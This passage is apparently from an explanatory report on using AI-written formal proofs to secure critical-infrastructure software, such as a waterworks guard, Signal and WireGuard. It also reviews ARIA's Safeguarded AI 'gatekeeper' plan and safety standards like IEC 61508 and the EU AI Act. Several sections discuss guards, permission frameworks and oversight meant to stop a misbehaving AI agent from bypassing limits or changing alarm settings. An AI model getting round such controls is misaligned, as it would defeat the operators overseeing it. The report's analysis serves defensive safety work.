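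Libnanews puts the total at about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary gives "over three million" lines, so the counts may include different things. The difference hardly matters for trust, because Lean checks the proofs and people have to examine only the specification and machine description. At 100 lines an hour, one full-time reviewer would need about six and a half weeks to read 26,000 lines, but more than 30 years to read 6.5 million.

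ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification, and that the agents then marked 1% of the codebase for a second look. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the agents produced a machine-checked proof that each faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is a better test than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. It also rules out a specification with impossible assumptions, like the negative inflow, because an attack has to satisfy the assumptions to count. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were known beforehand. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the current version.

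The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic components are correct. If the basic encryption function had a bug, the proof would still be valid, but outsiders might be able to read the messages. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app, which could copy a message before encrypting it.

Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which draws on reporting by Wired, says that DeepMind did the four weeks of work free of charge and didn't disclose what it had spent. DeepMind also benefited from earlier proofs about parts of Signal's code. A utility therefore can't tell from this project what a similar proof of its own software would cost. Kohli and Chaudhuri told reporters that they see the work as groundwork for securing other systems, including power grid software.

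### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company. The project used libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A small test program, called an entry point, passes each input to the library.

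Claude turned these existing tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem requires the compiled program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing can't establish this, because even a 16-byte input has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq checked them.

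Attempts to prove the theorems exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several:

- a counter that could fall below zero during decompression, so that the program might write outside its memory
- an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
- a read outside the permitted memory that depended on the order of operations on open files
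- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading structured text
- a logic error that let a program get around a restriction on loading files

The first bug occurs, for example, when a program tracks its remaining space with a 32-bit counter that cannot be negative and subtracts 1 from 0. The counter jumps to 4,294,967,295, and the program then acts as though it had 4 GB of free space. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

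Starting from fuzz tests avoids much of the difficulty of writing specifications, because a programmer has already decided what must not happen. However, the resulting property is weak. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would pass, because it would never crash. If the test also asserts that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, the theorem covers that too.

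The proofs apply to programs for RISC-V processors that run on a model of Linux, use a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and contain all their library code in one file. Many industrial controllers use Arm or other processors. An operator who installs the Arm version of one of these libraries runs different instructions, which the proof doesn't cover. The operator still benefits from the bug fixes if they are in the source code.

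The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) run to about 750,000 lines per entry point, compared with 480,000 for the entire seL4 kernel. They are this long because proofs about machine code have to account for every instruction, and an AI agent has little reason to be brief. No human team could maintain proofs of this length by hand.

### HighVoltage

HighVoltage is more directly about infrastructure. Galois' *High Voltage* describes it as a joint project of the verification company Galois and Math, Inc., whose AI agent Gauss turns informal mathematics into machine-checked proofs. The Center for AI, Security and Technology at RAND, an American research institute, conceived and funded the project.

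The target is the WireGuard handshake in the Linux kernel, about 1,200 lines of code. WireGuard encrypts traffic between two computers, which use the handshake to confirm each other's identity and agree on fresh keys. Galois says this code protects large private networks, industrial 5G and SCADA systems, which control rooms use to monitor and operate distant equipment. A water company could use WireGuard to connect its control room to an unstaffed pumping station over the public internet. A flaw in the handshake might let an intruder pose as the control room, or crash the station's computer with a malformed message.

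The project aims to prove that the code satisfies the protocol's specification and that it is memory safe. The two companies attempt the same proof separately:

- Galois uses VST, a mature set of tools for proofs about C programs in Rocq.
- Math, Inc. uses Lean, whose tools for this kind of work are newer, and helps to develop them along the way.

If the companies also write their specifications independently, a comparison could reveal mistakes that neither would notice alone.

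Galois hopes to reduce the work from person-years to days or weeks. In late August 2026, its project page listed no completed proof and no cost. HighVoltage was still a plan and had not shown that the method works on infrastructure software. Galois promises either a proof or a detailed account of what prevented one. Such an account could be quite valuable, because companies that sell AI or verification mostly publicise their successes.

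The handshake is harder to verify than its length suggests, because kernel code calls other parts of the kernel for memory, timers, locks and cryptography. The teams must either prove that those parts work or assume it. Several handshakes can also be in progress at once. A proof about the C code also assumes that the compiler translates it correctly, unlike the proofs for Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries, which are about compiled code.

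Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Code completed many complex proof steps, but an expert had to act as its project manager throughout. HighVoltage should show how much of that guidance real kernel code still requires. It is also a small step towards verifying the "millions of lines of legacy C code" that Galois says critical infrastructure relies on. A million lines is more than 800 times as long as the handshake code.

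Even complete success wouldn't stop an attack like the one in Ukraine, because the attackers used the electricity companies' own control systems, which would have had the right key.

### What the proofs cost

Several verification experts have compared AI-assisted proofs with manual ones. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that a proof about the Move programming language's borrow checker, which controls what code may do with shared data, took 27 working days. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a proof about part of a compiler. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean.

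| Proof | Time with AI | Time without AI | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move borrow checker, 39,000 lines | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months | Estimate |
| Part of the CertiRocq compiler, 7,800 lines | About 96 hours | Several months | A comparable proof that the same person wrote by hand |
| CompCert in Lean | 6 weeks | 6 years for the original, according to Tom's Hardware | The agents had the original to work from |
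| Signal's library | 4 weeks | Years | DeepMind's statement about expert teams |

The first row implies a speed-up of roughly four to five times, and the second probably more. These numbers come from people who chose the task, knew the subject well and succeeded, and they exclude unreported attempts. The CompCert comparison is the weakest, since translating a finished proof is far easier than inventing one.

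As AI reduces the time needed to write proofs, specification takes up a larger share of the total. Suppose a team needs three months to specify a program and 24 to prove it correct. If AI reduces the proof to one month, the total falls from 27 months to four. Three of those four months go into the specification, so even instant proofs would save only one more month.

DeepMind's researchers describe the same shift. In their paper, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, they say that most of their effort went into specifications and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, likewise found the trusted base harder to write than the proofs. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that formal verification can scale if AI automates theorem proving. This is plausible for proofs,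 but Galois sells verification, and its argument leaves out writing specifications, which AI has sped up least.

### When AI writes the specification

Having AI write the specification too could save the remaining months, but an experiment by Anthropic suggests that this is much harder. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs with 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where a program breaks a rule it should follow. In one method, the model reasoned through an informal proof that the code was correct and looked for the point where the proof failed. The model found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code.

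This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because a model given a rule that the researchers know is broken also learns where to look. Models are also getting better at finding bugs without the rules. Using a different method, ordinary code review, Mythos 5 found 11 bugs this way and its successor, Mythos 5.2, found 15. Memory may account for some of this, since recent models could recall most of the bugs that developers had disclosed by 2024.

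A more basic problem with inferring a rule from code is that the rule can copy the code's errors. Suppose the guard's programmer typed 8.9 instead of 8.5 in the formula for the lowest permitted pump rate. A model given only the code may write 8.9 into the specification as the intended limit and prove that the code meets it. But with the tank at 8.9 m, the guard would allow the pump to stay off, and an inflow of 0.5 m would raise the level to 9.4 m. The correct limit has to come from outside the code, in this case from the height of the tank and the rainfall records.

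Swarat Chaudhuri, a DeepMind researcher, told Wired that he doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam one has written. The work on cryptographic software in Rust and Lean shows a practical compromise, in which people or agents translate a published standard into Lean. The researchers then compare the translation with the standard, test it and prove general properties it should have. For the tank, a test might check that the specification requires a pump rate of at least 0.3 at 8.8 m, and a general property might be that a higher level never lowers the required rate. A specification with the mistaken 8.9 would fail the test but still have the general property.

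Infrastructure operators often lack a published standard to translate. The rules for a particular plant may be spread across manuals, old code and what experienced staff know. An AI could draft a specification from these and list the contradictions, but someone who knows the plant would still have to resolve them.

### What AI-written proofs could protect

These methods suit the software around an AI controller. At a waterworks, AI agents could try to prove that:

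- no message from a sensor can crash the program that reads it
- that program never turns "8.8" into "8"
- only computers with the right key can send commands to the pumping station
- the guard calculates its limits correctly, and no other program can change them

Proofs like these would make it harder for an attacker or a misbehaving AI agent to bypass the guard. This may be their greatest value for infrastructure, since the argument for leaving the AI unverified depends on the guard working.

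These proofs don't show that the AI makes good decisions. If a heavy storm is coming and the AI requests a pump rate of 0.2 when 1 would be wiser, the verified network still delivers the request, and the verified guard accepts it as long as the water level is below 8.7 m. AI agents also can't prove the guard's assumption about inflow.

Bugs can also remain outside what a proof covers, as they did in the verified distributed systems. The post quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes tests of a program verified in Lean. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the application's own code, but they did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

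### Old code, timing and upkeep

Much infrastructure software is old, and its source code alone may not determine what it does. Runtime Verification, another verification company, rewrote some C code from Linux in the language Rust and compared the two versions. The two versions gave different sizes for a memory buffer, which the code calculates by multiplying an image's width, height and bits per pixel and dividing by 8. For an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels with 32 bits each, the product is 3.2 billion, which is too large for a signed 32-bit number. The kernel's compiler settings make the number wrap around to about −1.1 billion, but the company had compiled the C code without those settings. Once it used the kernel's settings, the two versions matched.

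A proof about the compiled program avoids this problem, and it can work even if the supplier has lost the source code. But it needs an exact description of the processor, which may not exist for old or proprietary equipment. The original engineers may also have retired, so nobody may know whether a strange behaviour is a bug or a deliberate response to a quirk of the plant.

Control software also runs several activities at once and has deadlines. GE's alarm software failed because two processes wrote to the same data. The OSS-Fuzz proofs don't cover this kind of fault because they apply to single-threaded programs. A proof that a program "exits normally" also gives little assurance about a controller that has to run for years. If a program fails to release 1,000 bytes of memory after each message and receives one message a second, it loses about 86 MB a day. No single message causes an error,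 but a computer with 1 GB of free memory runs out in less than 12 days.

A proof that a result is correct doesn't show that it arrives in time. The frequency filters in the simulated 39-bus grid had to react within about 0.012 seconds. A filter that always computed the right correction but took 0.05 seconds would satisfy a specification of its output and still let the frequency fall too far. To prove that a program meets a deadline, engineers need to know the longest time each part of it can take on the actual hardware, including delays from other programs. The usual formal descriptions of processors state what each instruction does but not how long it takes.

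Finally, proofs have to be maintained as software changes. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about part of Signal's code that run automatically whenever an engineer changes that code. If a change breaks a proven property, the engineer immediately gets an error. Proofs about compiled code need more upkeep because a new compiler version can alter the instructions even when the source code stays the same.

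Claude wrote new proofs for repaired libraries, which suggests that AI should make this upkeep much easier. But an operator who learns of a dangerous vulnerability may still have to choose between installing a fix immediately and waiting for its proof. Operators may also come to depend on the AI supplier, since nobody else could update a proof of 750,000 lines. The existing proof remains valid for the old version, and anyone with the proof assistant can check it again without the AI.

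## What experts and funders expect

AI agents can now write proofs about ordinary software much faster than people can. It is less clear when anyone will prove useful properties of an AI system that runs a power grid or a waterworks. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to do this in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose budget it puts at £59 million. ARIA has since changed course. Its reasons are more informative than most opinion on the subject because they determined what it funded.

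### ARIA's plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, and Nora Ammann, who now runs it, are both among the authors of the case for guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues. The original plan had three parts:

- Researchers would create languages for plant models, specifications and certificates, and software to check them.
- A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools.
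- Applied teams would try out the result in fields such as energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials.

The AI would work behind a "gatekeeper". At a waterworks, for example, the AI might receive a model of the tank and a specification, and return a controller with a certificate. The gatekeeper would release the controller only if the certificate passed its check. The operator would get this controller instead of open-ended access to a powerful AI. According to Ammann, ARIA also hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should only be used in this way.

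The guarantees were to be quantitative. Ammann describes one kind of specification that limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. This can be hard to meet when nobody knows the existing system well. Suppose engineers can say only that the tank has between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of overflowing each year under its present controls. To prove that the AI adds no risk, they have to prove that the chance under the AI is at most 0.1%, even if the true chance under the old controls is 1%.

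### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million, then cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In the November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of the teams. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA moved the money into tools and widened their purpose from physical control to software, hardware and other fields.

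ARIA dropped this phase because it thought the AI was becoming easier to obtain, not because the AI was too hard to build. Events have so far supported that judgement for proofs about software. The clearest example is DeepMind's use of AlphaProof Code to verify Signal's encryption library in four weeks.

ARIA then abandoned a planned second call for projects in physical control and prioritised cybersecurity. Ammann's May 2026 thesis gives two reasons for the programme's new direction: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

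ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but now considers that assumption false. A gatekeeper can protect society from a powerful AI only if people can't use an equally powerful one without it. If they can, a demonstration on a power grid shows how a careful operator might use AI, but doesn't prevent others from using it without those safeguards.

That is a serious problem for a plan to make all powerful AI safer, but much less of one for a single utility. A water company that owns its pumps can put a guard in front of them regardless of what other countries agree to.

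Dalrymple also had a practical reason. He wanted results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. Hackers can attack a new firewall the day it is finished. A proof about a grid controller may depend on how equipment behaves in an exceptionally cold winter, and engineers may wait years for such a winter.

Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for connections across the open internet, which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use for links that once ran over dedicated wires. Like HighVoltage, the project to verify WireGuard's handshake, such a firewall would protect the connection but not check the commands sent over it. Dalrymple cites DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that the approach works. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

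ARIA's stated reasons for changing course do not include a failed attempt to prove something about a physical plant, so the change is weak evidence that such proofs are infeasible. It is still somewhat discouraging that a funder with this exact aim and specialist advisers decided it could achieve more elsewhere. Ammann also concedes that finding an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She has more hope for training a second network as a certificate, the method used in the drone and motorway experiments described earlier.

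### What is left of the plan for physical systems

The thesis still includes energy, transport and telecommunications as aims for when the tools have matured. Its list of possible applications includes grid dispatch, transmission planning, transport signalling and water treatment. ARIA will have little time to pursue them because the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In May 2026, ARIA still had some money for applications and was considering another funding call in 2027. Teams chosen through that call would have less than a year unless ARIA extended the programme. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

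She describes progress in terms of "scope", the kinds of system that people can model and verify, and "scale", how close the verified product is to real use. A firewall that utilities install would be a large advance in scale, but its scope would still be limited to software. An AI grid controller needs a large advance in both, because its model has to combine physics, chance and a neural network, and the proof has to remain valid after every change to the grid.

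Much of the work on scope is still theoretical. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to jointly produce a definition of the modelling languages about as long as a dissertation. One group, in Birmingham, works on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, which could extend probability bounds from requirements like "the voltage never reaches the limit" to requirements about order and timing. Another project aims to speed up the calculations for verifying neural networks.

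A common language could help where services depend on each other. For example, a power cut can stop a town's water pumps, so a proof about the water supply may also need a model of the grid. But the numbers in either model, such as the largest inflow or the time a backup generator takes to start, would have to come from elsewhere.

The applied projects that had already begun will run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It describes one in detail, SAILS, which concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This is sensible preparation, and it suggests that a lot of work is needed before anyone can state a theorem about a real operation.

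ARIA's programme pages list no results for energy, transport or telecommunications. Individual teams may have published some elsewhere, but two and a half years after publishing the plan, ARIA doesn't present a finished AI controller with a quantitative guarantee in any of these fields.

### The awards of 2026

ARIA's cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA asked for some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it. In mid-November, ARIA still said it would announce the winners in the coming months.

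Keystone, a collaboration with Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to verify the software that runs language models and serves their answers to users. A researcher on the project made it public in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). According to the paper, this software has an unusually clean specification for its size, because a language model calculates its next token (a word or part of one) as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens.

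The specification is probably less simple in practice, because the team will have to handle rounding errors. A complete proof would benefit a control room by ruling out errors in the serving software that change the model's answers, but it wouldn't improve the model's advice.

The call's premise, quoted in the paper, is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of writing proofs but less so of drafting specifications. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are, and lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

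ARIA has since opened a rolling call for more verified software. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner attacks each finished system. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in some rounds. The attacks should provide better evidence than a list of grants because they test working systems, while a good plan can be enough to win a grant.

### How experts rank formal verification

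Expert rankings cover more fields than one funder's decisions, but few directly address plants under AI control. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) place "formal verification of security properties" ninth among the ten most important areas of AI security. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in a workshop. Participants also ranked the areas by cost-effectiveness, and formal verification was not among the top six, which began with a hub for security resources and standards for simulated attacks.

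Their definition is narrower than this report's use of proof. It covers mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions by an AI, such as copying data out without permission. For a waterworks, this is closer to proving that an agent can't change an alarm limit than to proving that the tank never overflows.

Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third and research on AI that writes more secure code ranked fifth, both above formal verification in ninth, but both would need some of the same work. For example, a permission framework might let an agent change pump rates but not alarm limits, and formal verification could then establish that the agent cannot bypass the framework. The difference between third and ninth place is therefore a poor measure of how much a control room needs each of them.

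An approach can also rank high for importance and still be very unlikely to succeed. People may rank a cure for a disease first because nobody has one. The cost-effectiveness ranking comes closer to measuring feasibility, but it also depends on how much other measures cost. A resource hub can rank first because it is cheap, even if a proof would protect a plant much better.

Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of the people involved have a commercial interest. One author co-founded a company that monitors AI agents, and the disclosure lists formal verification among the recommendations that could expand its market. The security company Irregular, which employs three of the authors, helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the method or the recommendations.

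Larger surveys have a different problem, because they ask about more areas than most people know well. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and usefully treated importance and tractability as separate questions. If each specialist rated 20 areas, each area would get about ten ratings on average, and one or two enthusiasts could move it a long way up the list.

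*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* collected answers to 30 questions from 130 prominent experts in the field, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They know better than anyone why proofs fail, but they have built their careers on the belief that proofs are worth the effort. The survey also predates language models that can write long proofs, so any cost estimates in it are out of date.

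Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a RAND report on whether formal methods could secure the software and hardware that AI runs on, rather than the infrastructure that AI controls. Keystone works in the same area. A hopeful answer would support the view that a waterworks can run its AI on a computer that intruders can't take over, but it would give no reason to expect a proof that the water will stay safe.

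### Governments, philanthropists and investors

American institutions are also interested in formal methods, mostly for software. In a report quoted by Shull (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy for formal methods. The committee believes that these methods can prove "the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" in software. This claim is too strong, because a proof rules out only the vulnerabilities that its specification covers.

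Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) comes from an August 2026 workshop on formal methods for AI in national security and critical infrastructure. Its background note describes modern AI as nondeterministic and suggests that formal methods can "potentially provide guaranteed boundaries" on it. Runtime guards are based on this idea, and the word "potentially" fits the evidence for most plants. The workshop was meant to identify problems and draw up plans, so it shows interest in formal methods rather than results from using them.

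Fear of cyberattacks explains much of the preference for software. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) draws on discussions with more than two dozen experts and warns that AI is shortening the time attackers need. It proposes a series of technical meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, where participants would write guidance for infrastructure operators and work out what AI can already do to analyse old code. This is much more modest than verifying a whole control system, and a utility could act on it much sooner.

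*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that several philanthropic organisations have asked how to fund formal methods before AI-enabled crime overwhelms systems connected to the internet. It also says that some operators can't tolerate interruptions, so in the short term they would rather let attackers exploit a flaw than stop to install a patch. Funding proofs won't remove this obstacle, because verified software also has to be installed, and a waterworks that won't stop its pumps to install a patch may not stop them to install verified software either.

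Private investors have put in more than ARIA. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the verification company &Truth has raised $70 million and its competitor Harmonic $295 million. Harmonic's AI agent works with the programming language C and the chip design language Verilog, and chipmakers including Nvidia are testing it. The magazine also reports that a tool by the researcher Chuyue Sun and colleagues completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. Investors expect a market for verified code and chips because of figures like these, but the figures don't include the cost of modeling a power grid, which usually requires measurements on the equipment.

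Some people with long experience are more cautious. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its tests then found further defects in the verified code. He has a commercial interest in testing, but his account is consistent with the bugs researchers found around verified distributed systems. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, have the opposite commercial interest, but they warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI also automates the specifications.

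## What safety standards and regulators accept

If a safety system's failure could injure people, an assessor usually has to accept the evidence for it before a utility can put it into service. A verification company's word alone is not enough for any safety system. Assessors usually work from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, or an industry-specific version of it. The standard covers safety functions, which bring a plant to a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular hazard threatens. The guard on the water tank is one example.

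### From a hazard to a failure rate

Acceptance normally takes four steps:

1. The operator analyses what could go wrong, how badly and how often.
2. The operator sets a target for how rarely the safety function may fail.
3. The supplier collects evidence that the function meets the target.
4. Someone independent of the project assesses the evidence. At the lowest level this can be one independent person, but at the highest it must be a separate organisation.

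Part 5 of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), describes several ways to set the target. In the simplest, the operator divides the tolerable accident rate by the rate at which the hazard arises. Suppose an overflow would flood a room where people work, and the operator will tolerate one such flood in 5,000 years. Without a guard, the water would reach the limit once in ten years under the plant's old controller. The guard may therefore fail on at most one in 500 of these occasions.

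The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A "demand" is an occasion when the function has to act. If demands come at most once a year, the target is a probability of failure per demand, and if they come more often, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failures per demand, up to one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, more frequent demands |
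|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The guard therefore needs SIL 2. Suppose an AI then replaces the old controller and saves electricity by letting the tank fill almost to the limit, so that the guard has to act once a month. If the guard breaks, it will probably be needed again before anyone notices, so it must not break more than once in 5,000 years on average. That is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, so the guard now needs SIL 3, even though neither it nor the tank has changed.

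According to a brochure from the equipment maker ABB, the evidence must cover the function's redundancy, its failure rate and its "systematic capability", which is roughly how well the design process prevents errors. Failure rates for sensors and pumps come from records of similar equipment. Software doesn't wear out, and testing it for long enough isn't feasible at these levels. Showing with 95% confidence that the guard's software fails less than once in 5,000 years would require running it under realistic conditions for about 15,000 years without a failure.

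IEC 61508 recommends software development methods for each safety integrity level (SIL). It gives no recommendation on formal methods at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. A supplier who omits a highly recommended method has to justify this to the assessor. So the standard doesn't strictly require proofs, and it has no formula for turning a proof into a failure rate.

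The edition of 2010 lists AI only as a way of correcting faults, and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards.

### What the ISO/IEC documents add on AI

ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, in January 2024 to address the lack of AI coverage in mature safety standards. The report notes that some of these standards forbid AI and that the entry on fault correction is under review. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

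Its example scheme sorts AI by how it affects a safety function. At a waterworks, the levels might look like this:

- Level A: the AI is part of the safety function, for example by deciding when to stop the inflow.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only to develop the safety function, for example to write the guard's code.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by increasing how often the guard must act.
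- Level D: separation and limits on the AI's behaviour keep it from affecting the safety function at all.

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. For class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. One neural network can span several classes, because the software libraries that do its arithmetic may be class I while the learned model is class II or III.

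At level D, existing safety principles suffice for all three classes, and the AI may keep learning during operation. At the other levels, it may learn only during development, and no accepted method exists for class III. A language model that controls pumps would probably be class III, so under this scheme its designers would have to aim for level D. The model would be at level C because the guard has to act every month. To reach level D, the designers could add an ordinary controller that takes over at 8 m, well before the guard has to act, and run the AI on separate hardware.

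TR 5469 also reviews the methods in IEC 61508 and comments on how well each suits AI. It describes formal verification as possible to some extent but "hardly possible for the whole AI system" because of the size of the code. This agrees with the results on neural network verifiers and is another reason to concentrate proofs on the guard.

The report sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. The report's successor, TS 22440, has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. DIN, the German standards body, describes the first part as a companion to the existing safety standards. The project began in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is still an early stage, so assessors have no settled rule for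 AI and must work from the older standards and professional judgement.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains binding rules. It treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. They give the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and they exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

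This leaves some doubt about whether an AI that sets pump rates is a safety component. The Act's general definition also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover the AI if a bad command could cause a flood. But an operator with a verified guard might argue that the AI's failure no longer endangers anyone. The guard probably isn't AI under the Act if it applies a fixed formula that people wrote. On this reading, neither the AI nor the guard would be a high-risk AI system. A regulator may well reject the operator's argument, since it depends on assumptions about inflow and sensors that the guard can't ensure.

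The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- manage its risks throughout its life and control the quality of its data
- keep technical documentation and make the system record events automatically
- give operators the information they need and design the system so that people can oversee it
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

For infrastructure systems, providers normally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Operators must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

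The Act doesn't require formal verification. A proof can serve as evidence of robustness in the technical documentation, but it doesn't replace the other duties. For example, a proof that the tank never overflows wouldn't help meet the duty to record events.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and lifts. A utility that buys an AI controller today can run it for over a year before the duties begin, though older safety laws still apply.

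### Guidance for operators and a proposal for aviation

CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance in December 2025. The agencies warn that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office and business systems. They ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would be enough.

Much of its advice is about keeping control of the AI after installation. Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. Their contracts should require suppliers to disclose AI features and let operators switch them off. Operators should also test new systems on separate equipment before using them in the plant. The agencies also warn that false alarms can distract staff, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run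 the plant by hand.

None of this advice calls for a proof. But anyone relying on a proof needs a plan for when one of its assumptions fails, and a threshold for leaving AI control is close to such a plan. CISA also warns that problems under active AI control can escalate before operators notice, so an operator may need an automatic response as well as an alarm.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, but excludes more autonomous AI. EASA had already studied formal methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, using a neural network that estimates how long a bearing will last. The agency is therefore open to proofs as evidence, but its proposal includes no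 route to approval for an AI that controls an aircraft without human supervision.

### How a proof enters a safety case

A safety case often brings the evidence together. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and divides safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why the facts support the claim.

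They recommend that claims about AI state their conditions. For the tank, the claim might be: "While the AI controls the pump, the water stays between 1 and 9 m if inflow, sensors and equipment remain within the stated limits. If any of them goes outside its limits, the plant switches to a safe state." The argument is that every command passes through the guard, that the guard permits only safe commands, and that someone monitors whether the limits are met. The evidence includes the proof of the guard, an inspection of the wiring and test records for the pump.

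Lee and colleagues list what a reviewer should check about evidence from formal verification:

- whether the proof is sound and the tool qualified
- whether the verified model matches the system as built
- whether the proof covers the critical properties
- whether a reader can trace every assumption

Tracing an assumption is most useful when it identifies the person responsible for it. The table assigns the tank's assumptions to roles. A real safety case would also list a name and phone number in each row.

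| Assumption | Owner | Check in operation | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow is at most 0.5 m a minute | Hydrologist | Calculate inflow every minute; review if it exceeds 0.4 | Open the overflow channel |
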